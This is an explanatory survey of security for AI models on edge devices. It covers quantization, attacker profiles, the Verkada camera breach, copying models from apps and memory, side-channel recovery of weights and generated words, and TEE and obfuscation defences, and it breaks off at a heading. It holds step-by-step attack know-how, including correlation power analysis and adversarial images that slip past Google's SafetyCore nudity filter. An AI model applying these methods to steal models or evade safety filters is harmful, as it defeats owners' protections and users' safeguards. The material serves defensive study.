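# Privacy, adversarial robustness and explainability of AI models on edge devices

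## What changes when a model leaves the data centre

An edge device is a phone, camera, vehicle computer, wearable or microcontroller that runs an AI model where the data is produced rather than in a data centre. Examples include a heart monitor that raises an alarm by itself and a drone that steers by its own camera. Engineers run models on these devices to get faster answers, keep working without a network, and avoid the cost of streaming video to a server all day. Raw personal data can also stay on the device.

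A model on a server sits behind locked doors and a monitored network, and outsiders see only its answers. When the same model runs inside a doorbell, anyone who can open the device with basic tools can get at it. *SoK*, a survey of edge AI security (Wingarz, Lauscher et al., 2024), describes edge devices as much less protected than central systems, whose operators can watch every access. The devices also have little memory, time or energy to spare for defences. Yet people expect the model to keep its training data and its weights (the learned numbers that, with the architecture, determine what it computes) secret, to withstand inputs made to fool it, and to give reasons that operators, regulators and end users can use.

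### Phones, boards and microcontrollers

Edge devices vary enormously. The table gives one example of each main class. The phone figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems*, a set of benchmarks run on phones, and the rest come from *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* by Le, Le and Vo (2026).

| Class | Example | Working memory | Power of the class | What runs the model |
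|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | iPhone 17 Pro | 12 GB | 2–20 W | CPU, graphics processor or neural accelerator |
| Embedded board | NVIDIA Jetson Nano | 4 GB | 5–25 W | graphics processor or accelerator, usually under Linux |
| Microcontroller | STM32F746 | 320 KB | milliwatts | one small CPU, with little or no operating system |

The phone has about 37,500 times the memory of the microcontroller. Its memory is close to the 16 GB of the V100, the older data-centre chip that Le and colleagues use for comparison. A newer class of chip falls between boards and microcontrollers. It has a small neural accelerator beside the processor and draws tens of milliwatts.

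High-end phones now run language models. Apple's largest on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, has 20 billion weights and uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Apple limits it to devices with at least 12 GB of memory and gives the others a smaller model, so even Apple's customers do not all run the same model.

A microcontroller has two kinds of memory. Flash memory, typically about 1 MB, keeps the weights and the program when the power is off. RAM, which is much scarcer, holds the intermediate values of a calculation. The four common boards in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) have between 128 and 384 KB of it. If a model needs more RAM than the chip has, it may fail without any error message, according to *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers*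 (2025). A protection that needs a few extra buffers can therefore break the model. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) describes a far smaller chip, with 512 bytes of RAM and no circuit for multiplication, so software has to imitate every multiplication a neural network needs.

### One photograph, from lens to answer

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone models, uses the example of an app that checks skin for cancer. The user photographs a mole, and preprocessing code resizes the picture to the dimensions the model requires and scales the pixel values to a standard range. A program called the runtime loads the model file, which contains the architecture (the operations and their order), the weights, and extras such as the names of the possible diagnoses. The runtime also reserves memory for intermediate values and assigns each operation to a suitable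 processor. The last layer outputs a score for each diagnosis, and the app turns the scores into a message, such as a melanoma warning with a referral to a dermatologist.

A forward pass is one run of the model on one input. It is a convenient unit for comparing how much time and energy defences use. A defence that examines ten altered copies of each photograph needs ten forward passes, which take roughly ten times as much time and energy as one.

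Accelerators make it harder to estimate how much time and energy a defence will need. Le and colleagues report that moving data to and from memory often takes more than 60% of the energy used for image processing on an ordinary processor. Many accelerators avoid much of this by passing values directly from one arithmetic unit to the next, but some of them accept only 8-bit integers and a fixed list of operations. Anything else runs on the slower CPU. A defence that adds one unsupported operation may therefore need far more time and energy on the device than its arithmetic would suggest.

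A gradient measures how much a result, such as the model's error or one of its scores, would change if each weight or input value changed slightly. Training uses the gradient for the weights to adjust them step by step and reduce the error. The gradient for the pixels shows which small changes to the photograph would most alter the diagnosis. An attacker can use it to craft an adversarial example (an input altered on purpose so that the model gets it wrong), and a developer can use it to compute an attribution, a score for how much each part of the picture contributed to the diagnosis. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network, which needs intermediate values from all the layers. A forward pass alone can discard most of these values as it goes, and a small device may not have enough memory to keep them.

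With a cloud service, the phone only takes a picture, sends it and displays the reply. An on-device app runs every stage on the phone. An attacker with enough control of the phone can copy the model file, read the intermediate values in memory, or change the picture after the camera has taken it.

### Making the model fit

Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the result, either singly or in whole blocks. Quantization stores numbers at low precision, most often as 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit floating-point numbers, which cuts their memory to a quarter. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, set out the scheme that Google built into its software for phones. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* still uses the same formula:

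*r* = *S* × (*q* − *Z*)

Here *r* is the real number and *q* the stored integer, between −128 and 127. The scale *S* is the size of one step. The zero point *Z* is the integer that stands for a real zero, which must come out exactly because networks pad the edges of images with zeros. In the other direction, the device divides by the scale, rounds, adds the zero point and clips the result to the permitted range:

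*q* = clip(round(*r* / *S*) + *Z*)

Suppose the values in one layer run from −1.0 to 4.1. The 8-bit range has 255 steps, so *S* = 5.1 / 255 = 0.02. For −1.0 to map to −128, *Z* must be −78. Dividing a value of 1.234 by 0.02 gives 61.7, which rounds to 62, and adding −78 gives the stored integer −16. Restoring it gives 0.02 × (−16 + 78) = 1.24. The error is 0.006, and for values inside the range it never exceeds half a step, 0.01.

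The error is larger for a value of 5.0, which lies outside the range. The device stores it as 127 and restores it as 4.1. A larger scale would cover 5.0, as *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes, but it would also make the steps coarser for all the other values.

The point of the scheme is that the device can calculate with the integers directly. Each output of a layer is a sum of weights times inputs. Jacob and colleagues rewrite that sum as

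*q*₃ = *Z*₃ + *M* × Σ (*q*₁ − *Z*₁)(*q*₂ − *Z*₂), with *M* = *S*₁*S*₂ / *S*₃

where 1 marks the weights, 2 the inputs and 3 the outputs. The chip adds up the products in a 32-bit register. *M* is the only number in the formula that is not an integer, and engineers compute it in advance and replace it with an integer multiplication and a shift of bits. A chip without floating-point circuits can then run the whole layer. Google also fixes the zero point of the weights at 0, which spares the device a correction that it would otherwise have to recalculate for every new input.

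Jacob and colleagues found that quantizing after training worked well enough for large networks but significantly reduced the accuracy of small ones, where a single outlying weight could widen the quantization range and make all the other weights less precise. They instead simulated the rounding during training, so that the model learned to compensate for it. Apple used this kind of training for its 2026 models. Quantization alone does not make a phone model small enough for a microcontroller. MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, needs 1.7 MB of working memory in its 8-bit form, more than five times what the STM32F746 microcontroller has, so developers of the smallest devices also have to choose a smaller architecture.

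After these changes, the device runs a slightly different function from the one its developers first trained. Robustness test results and explanations obtained from the original model may not hold for the compressed one.

### Separate requirements

Secrecy, robustness and explainability are separate qualities, and progress on one does not necessarily improve the others. An attacker who cannot read any of a model's weights can still fool it by holding a misleading picture up to the camera. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, likewise treats its security goals as independent.

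A model may classify every altered picture correctly and still behave slightly differently on its training records than on new ones. An attacker can use that difference to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Wingarz and colleagues note that this attack, known as membership inference, can work even when the attacker sees only the model's final answer, without its scores or weights. Limiting it takes other methods, such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a result.

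Explanations do not by themselves protect privacy or make a model more robust to attack. If someone tampers with a photograph of a mole so that the model calls it harmless, an explanation can accurately describe why the model gave that answer even though the answer is wrong.

### Four attackers and their budgets

Whether a protection works depends on who is attacking. Oesch and colleagues distinguish four profiles, in rough order of the access they require:

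- Query access: the attacker chooses inputs, for instance by placing objects before a camera, and observes the outputs that the device shows anyone.
- Software control: the attacker controls an app, a driver or the operating system, but not the parts of the processor that the maker has walled off as a trusted execution environment.
- Device capture: the attacker holds the device and can read its storage, use its debugging connections, measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions, and make limited attempts to induce faults in the chip.
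- Laboratory access: the attacker can also open the chip's package and place probes on the circuits inside.

The order is only rough, because some attacks that force a chip into errors need software control but no physical contact, and a thief who has a phone does not automatically control its trusted part. Oesch and colleagues exclude from the four profiles both tampering in the supply chain and theft of the keys a maker uses to sign its updates.

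In their view, a claim is too vague unless it states the attacker's budget as well as the profile. The budget includes the number of queries or measurements, the time, the equipment and the number of captured devices. Without such numbers, "resistant to power analysis" could mean a delay of an hour or a year. For example, an attacker who holds a camera that runs its model 30 times a second can record the chip's power use for 108,000 forward passes in an hour and about 2.6 million in a day. A test showing that 100,000 measurements do not reveal the weights covers less than an hour of this attacker's work.

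The number of devices also matters because, when a whole fleet runs the same model, one successful extraction exposes every device. The attacker can then take their time perfecting adversarial examples on the stolen copy. The maker therefore has to weigh the cost of one attack against the value of every unit sold. Practical limits can weaken attacks as well as defences. Huang and colleagues conclude that many published attacks on models in phones rely on strong assumptions about how developers deploy those models.

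### The Verkada breach

In March 2021 an intruder gained access to more than 150,000 live security cameras made by the Californian company Verkada, without physical access to any of them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), filed on a referral from the Federal Trade Commission, Verkada had failed to take proper precautions during a scheduled update of its customer support server. The intruder used that server to obtain an account with "Super Admin" rights, then used the account to enter the web platform from which Verkada's staff could view customers' cameras. The intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals and prisoners in their cells. Verkada learned of the breach when a news outlet asked for comment.

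The figure of 150,000, which Oesch and colleagues also give, is the number of cameras the intruder could have accessed. The complaint says the intruder actually accessed thousands, and Verkada's *Summary* of the incident puts the number at 4,530 at most. The complaint also lists password hashes among the stolen data, but Verkada found no evidence that the intruder accessed the place where it kept them. Verkada settled, so the complaint's claims remain allegations. The FTC announced a $2.95 million penalty for marketing emails, not for the breach.

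The intruder used Verkada's "People Analytics" much as a paying customer would. The feature lets customers search footage by face or clothing colour. By Verkada's count, the intruder also ran commands on 25 cameras. The commands were harmless, but running them amounts to the software control described in the second profile, and the intruder gained that control through a badly configured server. Encrypted weights and adversarial training would not have prevented any of this, because the intruder did not need to steal or fool a model.

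In an earlier incident, in December 2020, someone installed malware on an old server for building the cameras' firmware and used it to attack other sites. Verkada did not notice for more than two weeks, until its cloud provider alerted it. The complaint does not allege that anyone altered the firmware, but a build server is an obvious place to attempt that kind of supply-chain attack.

The missing precautions were ordinary: strong and unique passwords, a second factor at login, accounts with only the rights they need, and central logs that someone reads. The U.S. Department of Justice named several low-cost measures of this sort and argued that any one of them would have prevented the March breach or reduced its impact.

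## How weights and user data are taken from a device

Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working imitation of the model, without the owner's permission. The Verkada intruder had no use for a copy of the model, but a competitor who copies one avoids the cost of training or licensing it, and a fraudster can practice on the copy.

An attacker can read the model from the device's storage or memory, imitate it by sending it many inputs, or measure the chip while it runs. Measuring the chip can also expose the user's data, such as the text of a language model's replies.

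### Reading the model from storage or memory

Anyone can download an Android app and unpack it like a zip file. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) unpacked 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores. Their software looked for libraries that run neural networks and for files that might contain a model, then calculated the entropy of those files, a measure of how random their bytes look. Encrypted data comes close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. Of the 1,468 apps found to have models on the device, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models. On Google Play alone, the share was 74%.

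Some of these models were valuable. One supplier, Face++, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its software offline. More than half of the 1,468 apps used liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera and not a substitute such as a photograph. A copy of such a model helps an attacker work out how to get past an identity check.

Google left the model in its SafetyCore service unencrypted. The service, introduced on Android in November 2024, checks pictures for nudity on the phone so that Google Messages can blur them. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the model among the files the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6. It was an ordinary TensorFlow Lite file, recognisable by the letters "TFL3" near its beginning.

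The file stored the weights as 8-bit integers, from which an attacker cannot directly compute gradients. However, it also contained the scales and zero points, which the researchers, from the company Skyld AI, used to turn the integers back into approximate real numbers. They noticed no significant difference in behaviour between the rebuilt model and the original. They used gradients from the rebuilt model to make small changes to three harmless pictures, and Google Messages blurred all three. They say the same method lets explicit pictures through, but for ethical reasons they did not publish an example. The changes are somewhat fragile, since saving a picture as a JPEG removes part of them. The researchers also tried and failed to reconstruct typical training images from the model.

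Encryption hides a model from someone who only unpacks the app, but the phone has to decrypt the model before running it. Sun and colleagues therefore chose 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models, ran them on their own phones and searched the memory for decrypted copies. They got the AI feature to work in only 29 apps, partly because many banking and loan apps required a local bank account or phone number. They recovered models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, although they report it as 66%. Many developers buy their models from the same few suppliers, so the same models with the same protection appeared in 347 apps. One loan app encrypted each model separately and then encrypted the archive containing them, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory.

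More layers of encryption do not help because an ordinary processor can only multiply by the actual values of the weights. The key and the decrypted model must therefore both be on the phone at some point. An attacker who controls the phone can wait for the app to decrypt the model and copy it as it is loaded into the runtime, without breaking the cipher. As Guyomard and colleagues point out, most runtimes are open source, which makes the loading function easy to find. Downloading the model again for each use does not help either, because the decrypted model must still be on the phone when it runs.

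Some attackers can reuse an app's model without seeing its weights. In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues built a tool that finds the few functions through which an app calls its model, then calls them with inputs the attacker chooses. The app's own code handles the file format, the decryption and often the licence check. The tool got the correct output from 1,250 (83%) of 1,511 popular apps that Google Play offered in September 2021. The weights stay inside the app, but the attacker gets unlimited answers without paying for them.

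Unusual file formats rarely stopped the tool, which worked on 940 of the 1,025 apps that used them. It worked on only 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models, but this is weak evidence that encryption helps, because the tool also failed on almost a third of the apps with plain, standard files. Ren and colleagues examined 50 of the failures and mostly found faults in their software, missing models and inputs that they could not supply.

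### Imitating the model through queries

An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs can still train a surrogate model to imitate it. The surrogate is judged by how often it agrees with the original. A cloud provider can limit queries or watch for suspicious patterns, but there may be nobody to do either on a device the attacker owns.

Ren and colleagues demonstrated this with a smile detector from an app with more than 100,000 installations. They ran the detector on a public collection of face photographs and trained surrogate models on between 3,000 and 24,000 of its outputs. They then made adversarial examples that fooled the surrogates and tested them on the original detector. The share that also fooled the detector rose from 11% with the smallest training set to 42% with the largest. This was a single app, but it shows how unlimited queries help an attacker.

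Cryptanalytic extraction tries to recover the weights themselves. It exploits ReLU, a common operation that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values alone. For example, the output of a neuron that computes max(0, 2*x* − 6) stays at zero until *x* reaches 3, then rises by 2 for every unit of *x*. An attacker who finds this bend at 3 and measures the slope after it can work out the weight, 2, and the constant, −6. A network has many such bends because each neuron switches on at a different place, and the attack uses them to reconstruct the network layer by layer. Carlini and colleagues published a version in 2025 that needs only the model's final label.

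Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) note in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that these attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically with 64-bit numbers, and have targeted only fairly small or simple networks. The attacker needs this precision to change the input by tiny amounts and see tiny changes in the output. The output of an 8-bit model moves in steps, which makes a real bend hard to tell from rounding. Most models on edge devices are therefore poor targets for attacks that use only inputs and outputs. Coqueret and colleagues (2026) extended the method to more kinds of network by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions to tell which neurons were active.

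### Measuring the chip

A chip's power use varies slightly with the values it handles, because switching a bit between 0 and 1 takes energy. Its electromagnetic emissions also vary, and sometimes its running time does too. Engineers call these unintended signals side channels, and they call a recording of one run a trace. Correlation analysis is a standard way to extract secrets from traces, and cryptographers first used it to steal encryption keys.

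The attacker has the device in hand, knows the network's architecture, and records a trace for each of many known inputs. The target is the running total that the chip keeps while it multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the products:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ, with *z*₀ = 0

Here *w*ᵢ is a secret weight, *x*ᵢ is the input that it multiplies, and *z*ᵢ is the partial sum so far. The attacker recovers one weight at a time:

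1. List every value that the weight could have. An 8-bit weight has only 256.
2. For each candidate, calculate the partial sum that it would produce for each recorded input, and predict the resulting signal. A simple prediction is the number of ones in the sum when written in binary. Another is the number of bits that change when the new sum overwrites the old one.
3. Compare the predictions with the signals in the traces, and keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with them.
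4. Use this weight to calculate the next partial sum, and start again with the next weight. At the end of a layer, calculate the layer's outputs, which are the inputs to the next one.

Suppose the secret weight is 3, its product with the input is the first term in the sum, and the signal is exactly the number of ones in the binary form of that product. The table shows the signal for four inputs, and what the attacker would predict for two wrong guesses of the weight. The binary form of each product is in brackets.

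| Input | Signal from the weight 3 | Prediction for a guess of 5 | Prediction for a guess of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (11) | 2 (101) | 2 (110) |
| 3 | 2 (1001) | 4 (1111) | 2 (10010) |
| 5 | 4 (1111) | 3 (11001) | 4 (11110) |
| 7 | 3 (10101) | 3 (100011) | 3 (101010) |

The correct guess, 3, has a correlation of 1 with the signal. The guess of 5 has a correlation of 0, so the attacker can discard it. But 6 also has a correlation of 1, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. Qaiss and colleagues found a similar problem in realistic networks. For the first weight in a sum, two candidates that differ by a factor of two nearly always lead to predictions within one bit of each other, and noise easily hides a difference that small.

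Batina and colleagues brought correlation analysis to neural networks in 2019 with an attack called CSI-NN. It recovered the architecture (the types, order and settings of the layers) and weights of small networks on targets that included an ARM Cortex-M microcontroller. Later attacks targeted faster chips and often recovered less. TPUXtract, an attack on Google's Edge TPU accelerator, recovers the architecture but not the weights. BarraCUDA (2025) needs millions of traces to recover weights from the general-purpose graphics cores of an NVIDIA Jetson Nano.

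Newer graphics processors also have units for multiplying matrices. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked these units on a Jetson Orin Nano with a probe placed close to the bare chip. They recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in the first layer of a two-layer network.

The researchers needed far fewer traces than BarraCUDA did, for two reasons. First, a graphics processor runs calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group use the same weight at once. The researchers predicted the combined signal of these threads, whereas earlier work had predicted the signal of a single thread. Second, they combined several moments in each trace, since a network that scans an image uses the same weight repeatedly. They give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. A camera running its model 30 times a second would produce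 either number in less than three hours.

However, the researchers had to set three out of every four inputs to zero to isolate one weight. An attacker would therefore need to control the exact numbers that enter the model, which would hardly be possible by pointing the camera at a chosen scene. The researchers say that extracting a complete model is still an unsolved problem.

Horvath and colleagues also measured a desktop graphics card running a language model, with the antenna a metre away behind glass, and found signals that depended on the weights. Their extraction test was much easier than a real attack, because they already knew seven weights and looked only for the eighth. Even so, with 2 million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in only one of three cases. They consider the attack impractical for now.

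Many developers adapt a public language model by changing only a small set of its weights. An attacker then needs to take only those weights from the device and can download the rest.

### Why exact weights are hard to recover

Qaiss and colleagues tested whether correlation analysis could recover a complete trained network. They simulated traces without noise to give the attacker the best possible conditions. Even then, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover all the weights of a small eight-layer image classifier exactly, whereas fewer than ten are enough to recover the full key of AES, the most common encryption standard.

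One cause is rounding, because the team used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which become more widely spaced as they get larger. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Suppose the partial sum is 8 and the input is 1. A weight of 0.5 gives a new sum of 8.5. The next possible weight, about 0.5005, should give 8.5005, but the chip rounds this to 8.5, so both weights produce the same signal. An attacker can separate the two candidates only with inputs that make the rounded sums differ, and these become rarer as the sum grows. About half of the inputs fail to separate neighbouring candidates for the second weight in a sum, and almost all fail for weights near the end of a long sum. AES does not have this problem because its operations are exact and a small change in a key spreads quickly through the result.

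The other cause is that the network is a classifier, so it gradually discards the differences between one picture of a cat and another, whereas a cipher makes its data look as varied as possible. Deep in the network, many inputs to a layer take only a few distinct values, and some are always zero. A weight that always multiplies zero leaves no signal. Attackers can reduce the problem by using ordinary photographs, which produce more varied inputs to the deeper layers than random pixels do, and by choosing the part of the image that gives the most variety for each weight.

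An approximate copy is much easier to get, because most of these errors do little harm. When two weights are so close that the attacker can't tell them apart after rounding, the difference usually doesn't affect the rest of the network either. ReLU removes other errors when the correct and incorrect values are both negative, because it turns both into zero. A weight that never affects the result can have any value in the copy.

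With 5,000 noise-free traces, the team built a copy of the eight-layer classifier that was about as accurate as the original, at 84%. Copying VGG-11, an older image classifier with 11 layers, took 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to recover, 200,000 traces were not enough to build a working copy, and the computing alone cost more than $5,000. The number of traces needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights matters little.

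Recovering only some of a model's layers still helps an attacker, who can keep those layers and train the rest. As Qaiss and colleagues recovered more layers, they needed fewer training images to match the original model's accuracy, and adversarial examples made using the copy also fooled the original more often.

Noise makes the weights much harder to recover. The team estimated a realistic noise level from the BarraCUDA experiments and simulated 12.24 million traces of a trained network. They recovered the exact values of 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and fewer than 2% in the second. An attacker could collect that many traces from the camera in the earlier example in less than five days, but would still not have the model.

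BarraCUDA had done much better with the same number of traces, but under easier conditions. Its target had random weights instead of trained ones, and its developers used the true values of all the earlier weights when they attacked each new one. When Qaiss and colleagues gave their simulated attacker the same advantages, it recovered about 86% of the first layer.

These results may not hold for most edge devices, which use 8-bit integers, because Qaiss and colleagues tested only floating-point models. They say that integer models may be easier to attack. There is good reason to think so, because an integer chip adds its products exactly in a 32-bit register, so neighbouring weights no longer disappear through rounding within the sum. The loss of variety in deep layers would remain. Kraken recovered 8-bit weights, but only from the first layer of a tiny network. Qaiss and colleagues know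 of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

### Reading a language model's words from its emissions

Side channels can reveal both a model's weights and what it is processing. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recovered words that a language model was generating on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, has about a billion weights and ran entirely on the board's main processor.

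A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, Llama summarises the text so far in a list of 2,048 numbers called the hidden state. It then multiplies this list by a large table to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. On the Raspberry Pi, this last multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds and gave off a signal that varied with the hidden state.

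The researchers chose 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression", and recorded the model writing each of them 2,415 times. They turned the recordings into images that show how the frequencies change over time, and trained an ordinary image classifier on most of them. On the remaining recordings, the classifier picked the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. It was still right 89% of the time when trained on only 250 recordings of each word.

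The test conditions strongly favoured the attack. The probe sat against the underside of the circuit board, right at the processor, and the researchers fixed the processor's clock speed. A signal from the board marked the start of the calculation. Every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the chosen word, so the word always came second in the reply. The training and test recordings also came from the same collection, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on another Raspberry Pi or on another day. The researchers suggest ways around these limits, such as finding the right moment by matching patterns in the signal. They also expect graphics processors to be harder to attack.

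Real conversations use far more than 50 words, so the team trained a second system to estimate the hidden state, from which they could rank the whole vocabulary. For 25 words the system had not been trained on, the correct word had a median rank of 54 out of 128,256. That is much better than chance and narrows the subject down considerably, but the correct word was practically never among the first five guesses. The simpler classifier also reveals the subject, because it remained highly confident on medical words outside its list. An attacker could therefore tell that the conversation was about health without knowing the exact word.

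In a final test, the researchers tried to reconstruct the user's prompt from the estimated hidden state. Every prompt asked the model to repeat one secret word after "hello", and the researchers recovered that word in 88.7% of cases. The test provides little evidence about longer and more varied questions.

An attacker who can run software on the same machine as a local model can attack it without a probe, by watching which parts of the processor's cache (its small, fast memory) the model uses. Alhalawani and colleagues cite work by Adiletta and Sunar, who recovered up to 40% of English text this way. They also cite an attack by Liu and colleagues that recovers the inputs to neural networks on edge devices from electromagnetic emissions.

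Local processing, which companies often describe as private, keeps data away from the provider's staff and servers, and from anyone who breaks into those servers, but not from someone who controls the device's software or can place a probe inside its case. A probe is an unlikely threat to a phone in its owner's pocket, but a more serious one to a health terminal in a waiting room, where an attacker might have time to open the case, fit a probe and leave it there. The terminal's maker could shield the chip, or disguise the calculations by masking their values and shuffling their order.

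## Protecting weights against copying and alteration

A maker can encrypt a model, sign it so that the device can detect any change, and decrypt it only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of the processor that even the operating system cannot read or change. This stops an attacker who unpacks an app or searches ordinary memory, as long as the decrypted weights stay inside the TEE. Most TEEs have too little memory and computing power for a large model, so many designs leave some of the weights outside, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to exploit this exposure.

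### From release to revocation

The maker of the health terminal in the waiting room could protect its model with the following steps, which combine a workflow from *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) with the recommendations of Oesch and colleagues.

1. The maker encrypts the model and signs a manifest, which lists the approved model, preprocessing code, runtime, accelerator settings and version numbers.
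2. When the terminal starts, code fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first program to load. That program checks the next one, and so on. Engineers call this authenticated boot.
3. The TEE sends the maker's server an attestation, which is a signed report of the software the terminal has loaded.
4. The server compares the report with the approved state. If they match, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.
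5. The terminal downloads the encrypted model, and the TEE decrypts it.
6. The terminal runs the model and no longer needs the server.
7. To update the model, the maker signs a new manifest with a higher version number. The terminal refuses anything older.
8. If the maker learns that someone has broken into the terminal, the server revokes its credentials and sends it no more keys or updates.

Attestation is reliable only if the part of the device that does the measuring is reliable. An ordinary app can report the hash of its model (a short fingerprint computed from the file), but an attacker who controls the app can make it report the approved value. Even a sound report describes only the moment of measurement. It shows that the right model was in storage, but not that the terminal used it for the next patient. A report on the main processor also does not cover an accelerator attached to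 it.

Revocation cannot recover weights that an attacker has already taken, and it can also cause harm. Oesch and colleagues point out that mistakenly cutting off a heart monitor that is working properly may be as bad as an attack. The maker therefore has to decide in advance what a device may keep doing while it is offline and nobody can verify it.

### Running the whole model inside the TEE

On most phones, the TEE is Arm TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world, for the operating system and apps, and a secure world. Arm designed it for small programs, such as those that handle cryptographic keys. A language model with 8 billion weights stored as 8-bit integers needs about 8 GB for the weights alone, and even the best-equipped phones have no more than 24 GB of memory.

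*TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless ran such a model entirely in the secure world. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block. Reserving 8 GB permanently would leave too little memory for the phone's other apps. Claiming the memory only when the user asks a question means moving other programs' data, which took up to 4.2 seconds in tests. The phone must then read the model from storage and decrypt it. Together with starting the software, this delayed the first word by 11.6 seconds. Because the neural accelerator belonged to the normal world, the main processor also had to read the prompt, which took 164 seconds for 512 tokens.

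The system shortens the first delay by loading and decrypting later layers while earlier ones are running. This works because a language model always uses its weights in the same order. When there is room, the system also keeps some of the first layers in protected memory between questions.

To use the accelerator, they split its driver in two. The full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, and any mistake could let an attacker into the secure world. They left most of the driver in the normal world and wrote a secure part of about 1,000 lines, which takes over the accelerator and starts the protected calculations.

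On a board with a Rockchip processor, the first token took 5.2–28.3% longer on average, depending on the model and the task, than in an unprotected version that loaded its weights in the same way. The system produced later tokens 1.3–4.9% more slowly. These slowdowns are modest given that all the weights stay inside the TEE. However, the design requires changes to the operating system, the TEE and the driver, which a phone maker can make but an app developer usually cannot.

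TZ-LLM protects against an attacker who controls the phone's software. Wang and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks on the memory from their threat model. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone who taps the connection to the memory chips may be able to read the weights.

### Splitting the model

Running the whole model in the secure world is very slow without an accelerator there. In *LoRO*, Xiong (2025) reported an average slowdown of 112 times for language models. Many researchers have therefore tried to keep only part of the model in the TEE and run the rest on an ordinary accelerator.

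DarkneTZ places selected layers in TrustZone. This makes membership inference harder, but anyone who controls the device can read the remaining layers.

Slalom keeps the lighter operations in the TEE and sends the large matrix multiplications to the accelerator. It hides the user's input with random noise and checks the accelerator's results. The accelerator still receives the weights in readable form, so Slalom does not keep the model secret. According to Mao and colleagues, it also slows ResNet-18 by a factor of 14.

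Leaving some layers outside the trusted execution environment (TEE) is risky when developers fine-tune a public base model on their own data, as many do. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can copy the exposed layers from the device, fill the gaps with the corresponding layers of the public model, and train the result briefly on a small number of the device's own answers. The attack works because fine-tuning changes the layers inside the TEE only a little from their public versions.

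Zhang and colleagues responded with TEESlice, which separates the public and private parts of a model before training. The public model stays unchanged outside the TEE. The developer trains small additional slices on the private data, then prunes them until they fit inside the TEE. An attacker who reads everything outside the TEE gets only the public model, which was already free to download. However, TEESlice cannot protect an existing model without retraining.

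### Disguising the weights

Obfuscation offers another way to use the fast accelerator. The TEE disguises the weights before handing them over, and corrects the results when they come back. The simplest disguises are to reorder the neurons and to rescale them. Take a network with one input, *x*, and two neurons whose results are multiplied by output weights and added together:

| | Original | Disguised |
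|---|---|---|
| First neuron | max(0, 2*x* − 1), output weight 3 | max(0, −10*x* + 40), output weight 0.5 |
| Second neuron | max(0, −*x* + 4), output weight 5 | max(0, *x* − 0.5), output weight 6 |

The disguised network has the same two neurons in swapped order, with one multiplied by 10 and the other halved. When *x* is 3, the original neurons give 5 and 1, so the output is 3 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 20. The disguised neurons give 10 and 2.5, so the output is 0.5 × 10 + 6 × 2.5 = 20. The two networks give the same output for every input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and dividing the output weight by that number cancels the change.

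Oesch and colleagues give the general rule. For a layer *h* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*) followed by *z* = *Vh* + *c*, the disguised weights are

*W*′ = *DPW*, *b*′ = *DPb*, *V*′ = *VP*ᵀ*D*⁻¹

where *P* reorders the neurons and *D* contains the positive multipliers. The rule is exact only without rounding, so an 8-bit model may give slightly different answers after the change. Rescaling also fails with some other common operations, such as ReLU6, which cuts off all values above 6.

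A thief could run this disguised network as it is, since it gives the right answers. To make a copy useless, designers keep the correction in the TEE instead of in the exposed weights. The accelerator then returns values in the wrong order and at the wrong scale, and the TEE corrects them. The correction takes about one operation per value, whereas the layer needs one multiplication per weight for each token. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the TEE therefore performs roughly 1/768 as many operations as the accelerator.

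### The dispute over obfuscation

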